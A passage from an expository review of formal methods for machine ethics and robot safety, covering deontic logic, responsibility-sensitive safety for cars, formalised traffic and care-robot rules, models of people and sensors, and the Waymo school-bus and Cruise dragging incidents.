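- an empty field, which violates nothing
- an empty public road, which risks damage to property
- a field with overhead power lines, which also risks damage to property
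- a field with people in it, which risks harming them

The researchers used model checking on all 15 combinations in which at least one landing site is available. They confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if it can't use the empty field. A pilot or regulator could read these results and object to them without knowing formal logic.

The policy ranks the road and the power lines equally because both violate the same principle. The labels also don't distinguish a field with one person at its edge from a crowded one, or a slight risk of collision from a certain one. Researchers have also used priority orders for traffic rules, which involve similar choices. The guarantee is limited to what the agent knows, since the agent picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

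### Proving that an action is permissible

A ranked list of laws always recommends a plan if one is available. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) instead proposes that a robot act only if it can prove the action is permissible. The paper uses deontic logic, which adds symbols for obligation to ordinary logic, so that a theorem prover can work out what a written code of ethics requires.

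Their example is set in an intensive care unit. Robot 1 looks after a patient on life support, whose organs could save five other people. Robot 2 looks after a patient in severe pain, whose medication is expensive. The researchers compare four codes. The first obliges robot 1 to end the life support. The second obliges robot 2 not to delay the medication. The third obliges robot 1 to end the life support and robot 2 to delay the medication. The fourth obliges robot 1 to keep its patient alive and robot 2 not to delay the medication. The researchers use the prover to check which code guarantees the best outcome, with one patient alive and the other free of pain. Only the fourth does; the second isn't enough because it places no obligation on robot 1.

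This proof assumes that the robots fulfil their strictest obligations, and shows what follows from a code if they obey it. A hospital would also need a proof like the one about the Asimov governor, which shows that a program obeys a ranking but does not address the consequences.

The organ case also shows that the decision depends on the rule. The decision component that Dennis, Fisher and Winfield built in 2015 puts humans first and adds up the predicted harm to them, so it would end one patient's life support to save five others. Double effect forbids this because the patient's death would be the means of saving the others. But the same component would readily have evacuated the smart home.

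| System | What researchers proved or checked | What it does if every option breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov governor | No available task ranks higher than the one it selects | Selects the least bad task |
| Aircraft agent | It selects the most ethical available plan, as far as it knows | Selects the least bad plan |
| Smart home | Whether it evacuates people in every fire, which it did not | Permits nothing |
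| Deontic logic | Which ethical code guarantees the best outcome | Stops and asks a human if it can't settle the question |

Bringsjord and colleagues show the sort of formula that Asimov's First Law would require: for every robot, every human and every state of affairs, if that state would injure the human, the robot ought to see to it that it doesn't occur. They did not formalise the Laws themselves, which need a more expressive logic than their example. The formula leaves "injure" undefined and obliges every robot to prevent every injury, however far away.

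*Formal Raising* (2026) describes more recent work that combines deontic logic with statements about time. Priya and Rao applied automated theorem proving to loan-prediction systems and to COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Ghosh and Smith used a related approach for an uncrewed aircraft.

Standard deontic logic has a serious problem with broken obligations, which Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate with a paradox by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A surgeon called Jones ought to perform a life-saving operation. It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient that he will. If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. Jones doesn't perform it. The first two statements imply that he ought to tell the patient, and the last two imply that he ought not to. The logic doesn't allow contradictory obligations, so it can't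 describe this ordinary situation consistently.

In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. A robot that must prove an action permissible before taking it could then prove any action permissible, including ending the life support. One negligent surgeon would be enough to cause this, even if the robots never broke a rule. Some deontic logics avoid the paradox, and in 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues were still adapting them for use by a machine.

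## Traffic law and social norms written as formal rules

Researchers invented most of the ethical codes in the previous section for their own experiments. Traffic law is an existing code that legislators wrote, courts interpret and millions of people more or less follow. It covers much more than collisions, though far less than harm in general, so it is a good test of how much formal rules can express beyond a stopping distance.

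### Never causing a collision

Mitsch and colleagues ruled out only the collisions for which their robot was to blame. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye do the same for cars, replacing "never be in a collision" with "never cause a collision". Their model, responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

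One reason to want a proof that a self-driving car is safe is that testing takes too long. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. To show statistically that a car is a thousand times safer, its makers would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever they changed the planning software.

RSS formalises five common-sense rules. Drivers should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, or take the right of way when nobody has given it to them. They should be careful where they can't see far, and avoid an accident whenever they can do so without causing another. The last rule is a limited version of the First Law's inaction clause.

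To avoid hitting the car in front, a driver needs a gap of more than

v_r ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time. During that time, the rear car may accelerate by at most a. It then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.25 m before it brakes and 120.1 m while braking from 31 m/s. The front car needs 56.25 m to stop, so the gap must be more than 79.1 m. This proof assumes that the car ahead keeps moving forwards and brakes no harder than a set limit, whereas the proof about ground robots allowed an obstacle to reverse direction instantly. Assuming that the front car is stationary would increase the gap to 135.4 m, and motorway traffic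 would hardly flow.

Once the gap is too small, the situation counts as dangerous and the rear car must make the "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at no less than *b* until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof is by induction, like the earlier ones. Whenever a safe gap becomes unsafe, there is still just enough room for the proper response.

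Under RSS, if two cars collide and one of them didn't respond properly, that car is responsible. Because RSS defines responsibility by conduct, an investigator can determine who is to blame from a recording of positions and speeds, without working out what would have happened otherwise. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also show that if all road users respond properly and the assumptions hold, there are no accidents.

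Safety depends heavily on the values the rule assumes, such as how hard the front car can brake. If the front car in the example brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8, it stops 6.25 m sooner, and a car following at 80 m can hit it even while obeying the rule. Assuming a higher limit is safer but requires longer gaps between cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values because they define what drivers may reasonably assume about one another.

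In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff object that RSS has no legal basis because it doesn't come from any country's traffic law. The developers of RSS can reply that it is based on the duty of care, but a car could satisfy their interpretation of that duty and still run a red light at an empty junction.

Another criticism, made in *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), is that RSS uses equations of motion and leaves the rules themselves informal, so nobody can derive their consequences. The paper supplies a version in deontic logic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof in KeYmaera X that cars following RSS don't collide, though the proof covers only movement along the lane.

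According to *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018), two cars that receive information late may disagree about when the danger began, and it is no longer obvious that every accident has such a moment. The paper still derives a theorem that a car that follows the policy will not be responsible for an accident.

### From a statute to a formula

Other researchers start from the law itself. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated nine rules for German motorways into logical formulas, using national regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They explain that traffic law is usually vague because courts have to judge cases with little evidence. An autonomous car can apply more exact rules because it records the traffic around it.

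The rule about following distance shows how a traffic law is translated into a formal rule. The first step is to restate the relevant section of the regulations in ordinary language that a lawyer can check. In this version, a car must stay far enough behind the vehicles in its lane to avoid a collision even if they stop suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in, the car has a fixed time to restore the distance.

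They then define each term. "In front" means that the other vehicle's rear bumper is ahead of the car's front bumper. A vehicle is cutting in if it occupies more than one lane, including the car's own, and is heading towards the car's side of the road. Finally, they combine the terms in metric temporal logic, which can express time limits. G means "at every moment" and O[0, 3 s] means "at some moment in the last three seconds". Slightly simplified, the rule is

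G(same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s](cut-in begins) ⇒ safe distance)

In words, the car must keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle began cutting in within the last three seconds.

"Safe distance" needs a formula too, and theirs is nearly the same as the one in RSS. But they assume a reaction time of 0.3 s and braking of 10 m/s² for the rear car and 10.5 m/s² for the front car. With these values, two cars at 30 m/s need a gap of 11.1 m, compared with 79.1 m in the example above. Each distance is provably safe under its own assumptions, and nearly all of the difference comes from the assumed values.

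Other vague expressions need numbers as well:

| Expression | What the formula checks |
|---|---|
| Braking "abruptly" | The car slows by more than 2 m/s² (relative to the vehicle ahead, if there is one) |
| Impeding the traffic flow | The car is at least 54 km/h below the speed it could drive |
| "Slightly" faster than traffic to the left | The difference is less than 20 km/h |
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane are moving at 10 km/h or less |

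The rule against braking abruptly without a reason shows how easily a translation can go wrong. The printed definition of unnecessary braking has the form "if the car is slowing down, then it has no good reason to". In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so by this definition a car that cruises at a steady speed is braking unnecessarily. The formula needs "and" instead of "if … then", and the error must be a misprint, because 95% of the recorded vehicles passed the test. The corrected formula still covers only reasons that involve other vehicles, so a car that brakes hard for a deer on an empty road breaks the rule.

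Maierhofer and colleagues tested the rules on several-second recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. About 63% kept a safe distance throughout and 78% kept to the speed limit, but only 37% obeyed every rule tested. These shares imply that fewer than 2% broke more than one rule, so most drivers who followed too closely were not speeding.

The result for distance is striking because 11 m at 108 km/h is a gap of less than 0.4 s. Part of the explanation may be that the required gap grows when a driver catches up with slower traffic, reaching 42 m at 35 m/s behind a vehicle doing 25 m/s. In any case, a proof about an autonomous car can't rely on other drivers obeying the law.

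In 2022, Maierhofer and colleagues formalised five rules for intersections, some of which forbid a driver to "endanger" others. In their formula, a car endangers another if it is in the area where their paths cross and the other has to brake for it, or will be in that area within a second. A car must also wait half a second after the other has left. This is about as close as traffic law comes to a formula for harm, and it uses only positions, times and braking. It works because being in the path of a moving car is a reliable sign of danger, whereas a household robot has no single measurement as useful.

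About 90% of the recorded vehicles complied with the rule for stop signs, which requires them to stand still for three seconds in front of the line. That figure overstates compliance at stop signs, because most of the vehicles never passed one. Of those that did, more than a fifth must have broken the rule. Many rolled slowly over the line or stopped just past it.

The intersection rules don't yet cover pedestrians and cyclists, the people a car can most easily injure, or buses and signals from police officers. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive formal set of traffic rules in the literature. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes, as a research plan, running formalised rules side by side to find conflicts.

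Language models might speed up the work. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, lists a 2024 system called TR2MTL that uses a language model to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic. The braking formula shows why somebody still has to test the output. It is grammatical and each part looks sensible, but running it on recorded traffic would expose the mistake at once, because nearly every car would fail. But recordings can't expose a rule that is too lenient about something that never happens in them. No vehicle in the motorway data made a U-turn, for example, so a formula that permitted U-turns would have given the same perfect score. For the intersection rules, the researchers added artificial scenarios, including some in which a vehicle breaks a rule.

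### When a car can't obey every rule

Sometimes a car can obey one rule only by breaking another. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe rulebooks, a method they used on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities. Each rule measures how badly a possible course of events violates it, and the measurements and priorities together rank the possible courses of events.

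Suppose a parked van blocks a lane beside a solid centre line. The car must not hit anyone, cross the line or hold up traffic, in that order of priority. Waiting breaks only the rule about traffic, perhaps by ten minutes, while driving round the van breaks only the rule about the line, perhaps by ten metres. The car therefore waits, even if the van stays there all day. If the designers swap the two lower priorities, the car drives round. If they leave those two rules unranked, neither option is better and the car may choose either.

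Minimum-violation planning searches for the route that ranks best in such a ranking. Reyes Castro and colleagues published an algorithm for it in 2013. Because the rules measure the size of a violation, the planner can choose a route that crosses the line for five metres over one that crosses it for fifty, whereas Asimov's strictly ordered laws distinguish only between obeying and disobeying.

As with the governor for Asimov's laws, the designers may have to add a tolerance for trivial violations, and a proof would not show that they chose the right order.

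### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stay stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to students who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. The investigation summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025), lists no crashes or injuries.

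Waymo explained the problem in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included features to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify the car as being in the way and drive on. The features were already in use, but the problem appeared only after an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. By 17 November it had updated every car so that moving out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped.

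The priorities were wrong before anyone noticed, and whether the fault showed could depend on how good the software's predictions were. A proof that the cars never hit anyone would have missed the fault, because they didn't hit anyone, but a check of the priorities might have found it. When Bremner and colleagues verified their governor, they let the simulator's predictions take every possible value. The same approach would cover the case in which the software predicts, rightly or wrongly, that the car is blocking the bus it has stopped for.

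Correcting the priorities was not enough. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Its software sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. This time the software acted on false information, which no order of priorities can protect against.

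On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

### Rules for robots in homes and care

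No legislature has written an equivalent of traffic law for robots in the home, so developers of care robots have to collect the rules themselves from lawyers, ethicists, regulators and the people who will live with the robots. One format for these rules is the SLEEC rule, named after social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that SLEEC rules govern how a system responds to particular circumstances, not its overall goals.

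A rule has the form "when something happens, respond in this way, unless there is an exception", and the exception may have its own response. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translates such rules into logic that standard solvers can use. For example, "when A then B, unless C, in which case D" becomes (A ∧ ¬C ⇒ B) ∧ (A ∧ C ⇒ D).

Suppose the people advising on a care robot propose three rules:

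- When the user falls, then call support within 2 minutes.
- When the robot calls support, then send video within 1 minute.
- When the user falls, then do not send video for 10 minutes.

A nurse might suggest the video, and a user might object to strangers seeing her on the bathroom floor. The robot can obey any two of these rules but not all three, because a fall leads to a call within two minutes and a video within three. One solution is to add an exception to the video rule: "unless the user has fallen in the last 10 minutes, in which case describe the situation in words".

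*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes two kinds of automatic check for such problems and illustrates them with an assistive robot called ALMI. One compares rules in pairs, taking account of their order and timing. It would find no conflict among the three rules above. The other uses a tool called LEGOS-SLEEC to check the whole set of rules together, so it can find conflicts that don't appear in any pair. According to the paper, if developers can't find a workable combination of rules and capabilities, it isn't feasible to build an agent that complies with the rules.

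Checks can also find redundant rules. If someone adds "when the user falls, then call support within 5 minutes", the robot's behaviour doesn't change, because an existing rule already requires it to call within two minutes. The extra rule is still worth investigating, since its author may have thought that users would have five minutes to get up on their own.

A set of rules can pass every check and still not cover a user who has chest pains but doesn't fall. The conditions also need definitions, as in traffic law. The robot has to detect a fall, which is fairly concrete, but another rule might depend on whether the user is upset. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, so a user might be upset to degree 0.7. That describes people better than yes or no, but the robot must still either call someone or not,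 so somebody has to decide what degree is enough.

### Duties for the people who deploy robots

Robin Murphy, a roboticist, and David Woods, a specialist in how people work with machines, argued in 2009 that Asimov's laws wrongly assign duties to the robot. A robot is legally a product, so its owner or manufacturer is liable for what it does. They proposed replacing the First Law with a rule that people may not deploy a robot unless the system of humans and robots meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.

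Their replacement for the Second Law requires a robot to respond to people in ways that suit those people's roles, instead of obeying everyone. They ask whether a robot in a hospital corridor should only avoid hitting people or also acknowledge them, perhaps by saying "excuse me". Their replacement for the Third Law would let a robot protect itself as long as it can hand over control smoothly.

The school-bus case fits their view well. NHTSA held Waymo responsible, and Waymo had to find the fault, repair the software and report what it had done. When the remote assistant in Michigan gave the wrong answer, the combined system failed, even if the car followed its rules perfectly. A proof about the software alone would not have covered the assistant.

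Even if the duty falls on the company, its engineers still need formal rules to tell the car what to do at a school bus. "The highest standards of safety and ethics" is no easier to write as a formula than "do no harm", but regulators and courts can apply such a standard to people without a formula, by examining what they did and what they should have known. Murphy and Woods want robots to carry recorders, like the black boxes in aircraft, so that investigators can see what happened. For a rule such as "stay stopped while the stop arm is out", a good recording is enough to show whether the car obeyed.

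## What the proof assumes about people and sensors

The remote assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the Waymo car acted on this false statement about the bus in front of it. A proof about a robot depends on many statements of this kind being true, and together they make up the proof's environment assumption φ.

For a robot among people, φ has to cover how fast people move, what they will do, what the sensors report and how the machine responds to its own commands. Each of these is harder to state for a broader requirement:

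| Assumption about | Never touch anyone while moving | Hand someone a hot drink without scalding them | Never let anyone come to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | People move at most at speed V | Her hand moves at most at some speed | How people move near every hazard |
| Intentions | None | She wants the cup and will grip it before the robot lets go | What each person is trying to do, and whether they heed warnings |
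| Sensors | The measured distance is nearly right | The robot can tell a grip from a touch | The robot recognises every hazard and everyone at risk from it |
| Machine | It brakes at least as hard as b, within a time ε | The arm doesn't jerk and the gripper opens smoothly | Every part works, including the voice that gives warnings |

An engineer can check everything in the first column with a stopwatch and a tape measure. The hot drink requirement already depends on assumptions about people's attention and intention, which nobody can measure directly. For the last requirement, φ has to describe daily life.

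The earlier example assumed that people move at no more than 1.6 m/s, which covers a brisk walk but not a running child. If V is 5 m/s instead, the distance the robot needs before it may accelerate rises from 1.45 m to 3.66 m. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* points out that people grow less cautious around a machine as they get used to it, for example by passing closer to obstacles. An assumption that was true in the robot's first week may be false six months later. The article adds that robots of one type can reasonably share a model, but that no model of a "typical" human exists.

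### Three ways to model a person

The proofs about ground robots treat a person as an obstacle with a speed limit. If she stays within that limit, the guarantee always holds, even if she is trying to get in the way. To meet it, robots have to move cautiously, like the ones that had to creep through doorways. The model also includes only her position and speed, so it can't be used to show that a robot won't exhaust the patient it is guiding.

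Researchers at the Politecnico di Milano have tried to include more of the person. Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, modelled a robot that leads a patient along a hospital corridor. The patient's fatigue F runs from 0 (rested) to 1 (exhausted). After she has walked for t seconds from a rested state, it is

F = 1 − e^(−λt)

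and it falls again while she rests. With their value for λ, 0.005 per second, F is 0.78 after five minutes and 0.99 after fifteen. (Taken literally, the formula never reaches 1, so in practice "exhausted" must mean very close to it.) The robot starts and stops at random, which stands in for all the reasons a real robot might have, and the patient walks whenever it moves.

The researchers used statistical model checking, which estimates a probability from many random runs of a model instead of searching all its states. The patient's probability of collapsing while the robot was moving was negligible for the first five minutes but passed 90% after two hours. They suggest that the robot monitor her fatigue, perhaps by measuring how far she has fallen behind, and stop to let her rest.

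That patient always does as she is told, but the one in *Formal Verification of Human-Robot Interaction in Healthcare Scenarios*, by Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, may ignore the robot. The model represents her free will as a random choice of when to start or stop walking, though she still walks at a constant speed and can't choose her own route. How quickly she tires depends on her age and medical condition. The group later added human errors, whose likelihoods a designer can adjust for people who are inexperienced or inattentive.

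This method gives a probability, such as a 90% chance that the robot completes its round before anyone is exhausted. That is useful for planning a hospital's day but is weak evidence about rare injuries. By a standard statistical bound, about 18,400 runs are enough to estimate any probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. About three million runs without an injury are needed to show, with the same confidence, that injuries occur in fewer than one run in a million. Even then, the result does not account for people slipping on a wet floor unless the model includes slipping.

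The probabilities must also be estimated. Lestingi (2024), in *Model-Driven Development of Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions*, describes using field data to learn a better model of human behaviour and then repeating the analysis. This should improve the estimates for common behaviour, but it can't help much with a patient who reacts in a way that nobody in the data did.

The third kind of model is a game in which the person is the robot's opponent. As Lestingi and colleagues explain, Bersani and colleagues modelled people as players whose moves the robot can't control, and software automatically constructed a controller that accounts for unpredictable human moves. In such a game, the software searches for a strategy that wins whatever the person does within the rules. If it finds one, the guarantee is absolute, as it is for the obstacle with a speed limit. If it searches every possibility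 and finds none, no controller can meet the requirement under those assumptions.

For a requirement such as "never touch anyone while moving", modeling a person as an obstacle with a speed limit already treats her as an opponent, because the proof covers her worst possible move. If the robot must also complete a task, an opponent may be able to stop it from ever finishing. Suppose the hospital cart from the first example must reach the ward at the far end of its twenty-cell corridor and has no room to pass anyone. A person can block it forever by standing in the middle. If the designers assume that nobody stands still for more than three turns, she can still block it by stepping back and forth between two cells. If they instead assume that she leaves the corridor within 30 turns of entering it and stays out for at least 20, the cart can always arrive within about 50 turns.

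Modeling people as an opponent is therefore a good way to find loopholes in φ that are easy to miss when imagining reasonable pedestrians. But the assumption that finally makes the cart's task possible would fail if two nurses stood chatting in the corridor. The model is also of little use for tasks that need cooperation, since a robot can't hand a cup to someone who is determined not to take it.

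### Distances and children

All three models concern what people do, but a robot knows this only through its sensors. A theorem about distance applies only if the robot knows the distance at least approximately. If the sensor's error has a known bound, such as 10 cm, the robot only needs to add a margin to the distance it keeps, as with the ground robots.

The bound on sensor error has to come from testing, which can't show that it always holds. Suppose the bound is 10 cm and tests suggest that the error exceeds it in one reading in a million. A sensor that takes ten readings a second produces a million in about 28 hours, so for a robot in constant use, the proof's assumption would fail nearly once a day on average. These errors also tend to come in groups, because whatever causes one, such as a glass door or a dark coat, is usually still there at the next reading.

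A margin doesn't help if the sensor misses someone, because there is no reading to add it to. The designers could instead assume that the sensor detects everyone within some fixed time of their coming into range, and add that time to the robot's delay. The robot would then keep a greater distance to allow for late detection, but no finite distance is enough if the sensor might never detect the person.

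An engineer can check a distance reading with a tape measure, because distance is defined independently of the sensor. But a camera image is a grid of numbers, and nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly those grids that show a child. To prove that software recognises children, its requirement would have to include that formula. Developers use large sets of images that people have labelled, but the labels only record human judgements about those pictures and don't define the correct answer for a new one.

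One way around this is to replace the concept of a child with something measurable. For example, a robot could take extra care around anyone shorter than 1.4 m. That would include an adult in a wheelchair, which does little harm, but leave out a tall ten-year-old. Another way is to treat everybody as a child, which makes the distinction unnecessary but the robot slower. A vehicle could go further and treat every object that might be a person as one. That works for a machine whose job is to avoid touching things, but a kitchen robot has to cut and heat some of the objects around it, so it has to decide which ones are human.

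### Correct decisions from possibly false beliefs

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues avoid much of this problem by proving less. Their agents are programs that store beliefs, which are statements such as "the human is in danger", and choose actions by explicit rules. A requirement can refer to these beliefs directly. With B for "the agent believes" and G for "at every moment", a rescue robot's requirement might be

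G(B(human in danger) ∧ B(safe path to her) ⇒ the robot decides to go to her)

The assumption φ no longer has to include accurate sensors. A model checker can give the agent every combination of beliefs and check what the agent decides. Ten yes-or-no beliefs have only 1,024 combinations at any one moment, whereas a camera could produce far too many images to search. Luckcuck and colleagues list a study that used this group's agent language Gwendolen and model checker AJPF for a rescue robot, a satellite and a pilotless aircraft.

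A proof that the agent decides correctly given its beliefs remains valid if engineers replace the camera, provided that the new one supplies the same beliefs. Engineers can also verify the decision-making program itself, instead of a model that might differ from the code. After an accident, investigators can ask separately whether the agent had false beliefs and whether it made the wrong decision from true ones.

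But the robot will rescue the person in danger only if its beliefs are true and its motors carry out its decision, and neither condition is part of the theorem. *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots* (2016) similarly observes that model checking of robot software in general needs heavy abstraction from the physical world and often covers only the decision-making.

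The list of possible beliefs may also be incomplete. If the rescue robot cannot represent "she is unconscious", the model checker will never test how the robot would respond to that. A robot whose sensors report no danger satisfies the formula by staying where it is, so the formula gives the designers no reason to improve the sensors.

### The Cruise collision

A robotaxi accident in San Francisco shows how much a robot's safety can depend on a single false assumption. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the events in a partly redacted technical report, which Cruise (2024) released with its lawyers' investigation.

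The pedestrian was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one when a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h. The Nissan carried her along and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which was travelling at about 30 km/h. The Cruise car braked too late and ran her over.

By then, several assumptions like those above had failed. The Cruise car's estimate put the woman's speed at about 1.2 m/s when the Nissan hit her, well below any reasonable maximum that a proof might assume for pedestrians. After the impact, she moved at the speed of a car. The Cruise software had checked whether her predicted path or the Nissan's would cross the Cruise car's path, but not whether the woman's and the Nissan's paths would cross each other.

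The car's response time also mattered. She landed in its lane, 6.55 m ahead, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely if it had requested braking by that moment. It sent the braking command 0.53 seconds later, after travelling roughly 4.4 m of the 6.55 m. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either.

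Koopman (2024) is more critical in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pointing out that the car had also accelerated, from about 9 to 22 km/h, while the woman was still walking across its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. He considers this inconsistent with California's rule that drivers must slow down for pedestrians in a crosswalk. A proof that assumed only a limit on her speed would have had to allow for her turning back.

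The dragging was a separate failure. In Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the company explained that its software was designed to minimise safety risks and other disruption after a collision. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was, depending partly on which side of the car had been hit. This is sensible, since a car that stops in a traffic lane after a minor scrape is itself a hazard. After the impact with the pedestrian, however, the software chose its response from two false beliefs:

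| What the software believed | What was true | Effect on the response |
|---|---|---|
| The impact was on the car's side | She was in front of the car, and then underneath it | It chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop |
| The car was not yet in an acceptable place to stop | It was already in the outermost lane | It set off to find one |

The software was wrong about the impact because it inferred the location from where its sensors had last placed the object. The woman was lying so close to the car that its laser sensors could barely detect her. Only one raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane. The software was wrong about the stopping place because the edge of the lane was mislabelled on its map. If it had been right about either, the car would presumably have stayed put. Instead, the car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 12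 km/h.

The car stopped again because the woman's legs were making its wheels turn at different rates, which the software treated as a loss of driving ability. Her legs were visible to one of the cameras the whole time, but the software never identified them. Koopman notes that the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet if it had not stopped.

Uncertainty about whether she was human did not affect the decision to pull over. After a collision, the software treated every object as a vulnerable road user unless it was a motor vehicle or something similarly large, so it did not need to define a person. It still failed to determine where she was, which seems a much easier problem.

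Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. As far as the published reports show, the car's decision followed from its rules and beliefs, so a proof that the car responds correctly given its beliefs could have succeeded.

A model checker could still find the danger if its model recorded the actual point of impact and the software's belief about it separately. The impact may be at the front or the side, and the software may hold either belief, which makes four cases. In one of them, the software takes a front impact for a side impact, and the car drives off with someone in front of it or underneath. This check doesn't require a theory of laser sensors, but it is hard to decide which false beliefs the model should allow. If it allows every error, including a false belief that the road ahead is clear, then no car can be shown to be safe unless it stays parked.

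Koopman recommends that after a collision a car stay still until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath, and that it wait briefly for remote assistance. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. Waiting would block traffic more often, and San Francisco had already criticised robotaxis for this. Koopman's rule would still depend on the software's estimate of where people are, but it requires evidence before the car moves, whereas Cruise's software needed evidence to stay still.

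Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. It said the car would have remained stationary on 2 October with the update, but did not claim that the software could no longer mistake where an impact had occurred.

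## From proved parts to a proved system

A car can drag a pedestrian even when its parts work as designed. The software that chose the Cruise car's response relied on an estimate of where the impact occurred, and nothing guaranteed that the estimate would be right.

Engineers can write down such dependencies as contracts, which state what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. Russell and colleagues hope to verify whole AI systems by combining such guarantees about their components.

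### Contracts that fit together

Suppose three suppliers build the distance sensor, the driving software and the brakes of a hospital robot. The numbers below come from the earlier stopping-distance example, for a robot moving at 1 m/s.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor | There is no glass nearby | Readings are within 10 cm of the truth and at most 0.04 s old |
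| Driving software | The sensor and brakes keep their guarantees, and people move at no more than 1.6 m/s | It decides within 0.05 s and accelerates only if the reading is above 1.55 m |
| Brakes | The floor is dry and the load is at most 50 kg | They slow the robot by at least 2 m/s² |

The guarantees for the sensor and the brakes satisfy most of the driving software's assumptions. The remaining assumptions, about glass, floors, loads and walking speeds, form the environment assumption φ for the whole robot.

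The assume–guarantee rule makes this precise. Suppose component 1 guarantees G₁ whenever its assumption A₁ holds, and component 2 guarantees G₂ whenever A₂ holds. The whole system then satisfies ψ in any environment that satisfies φ, provided that

- φ and G₂ together imply A₁
- φ and G₁ together imply A₂
- φ, G₁ and G₂ together imply ψ

The rule is safe to use if at least one of the guarantees can be established without the other. This condition is met here because the sensor's accuracy doesn't depend on the driving software.

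Contracts also make parts easier to replace. If the hospital buys a camera whose readings may be 0.08 s old, the total delay rises from 0.09 s to 0.13 s. That is more than the 0.1 s in the stopping-distance proof, so the robot needs a reading of 1.67 m before it may accelerate. An engineer can discover this by comparing two contracts before fitting the camera.

The same reasoning works for two robots. Each robot's proof treats the other as an obstacle that moves at no more than 1.6 m/s, and each robot can keep to its own speed limit whatever the other does. Passive safety then means that neither touches the other while moving. A collision requires at least one robot to be moving, so the two never collide. Passive safety gives a person a weaker guarantee, because a person can still walk into a stopped robot.

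### Two safe robots and a blocked exit

Suppose these two robots enter a fire-exit corridor from opposite ends. The corridor is 1.2 m wide and each robot is 0.8 m wide, so they can't pass. They slow down as they approach, then creep forward while the distance test allows it. The test lets a stationary robot move only if its reading is at least 0.35 m, so they end up about that far apart. In the basic version of the proof, robots only drive forwards, so neither can back out.

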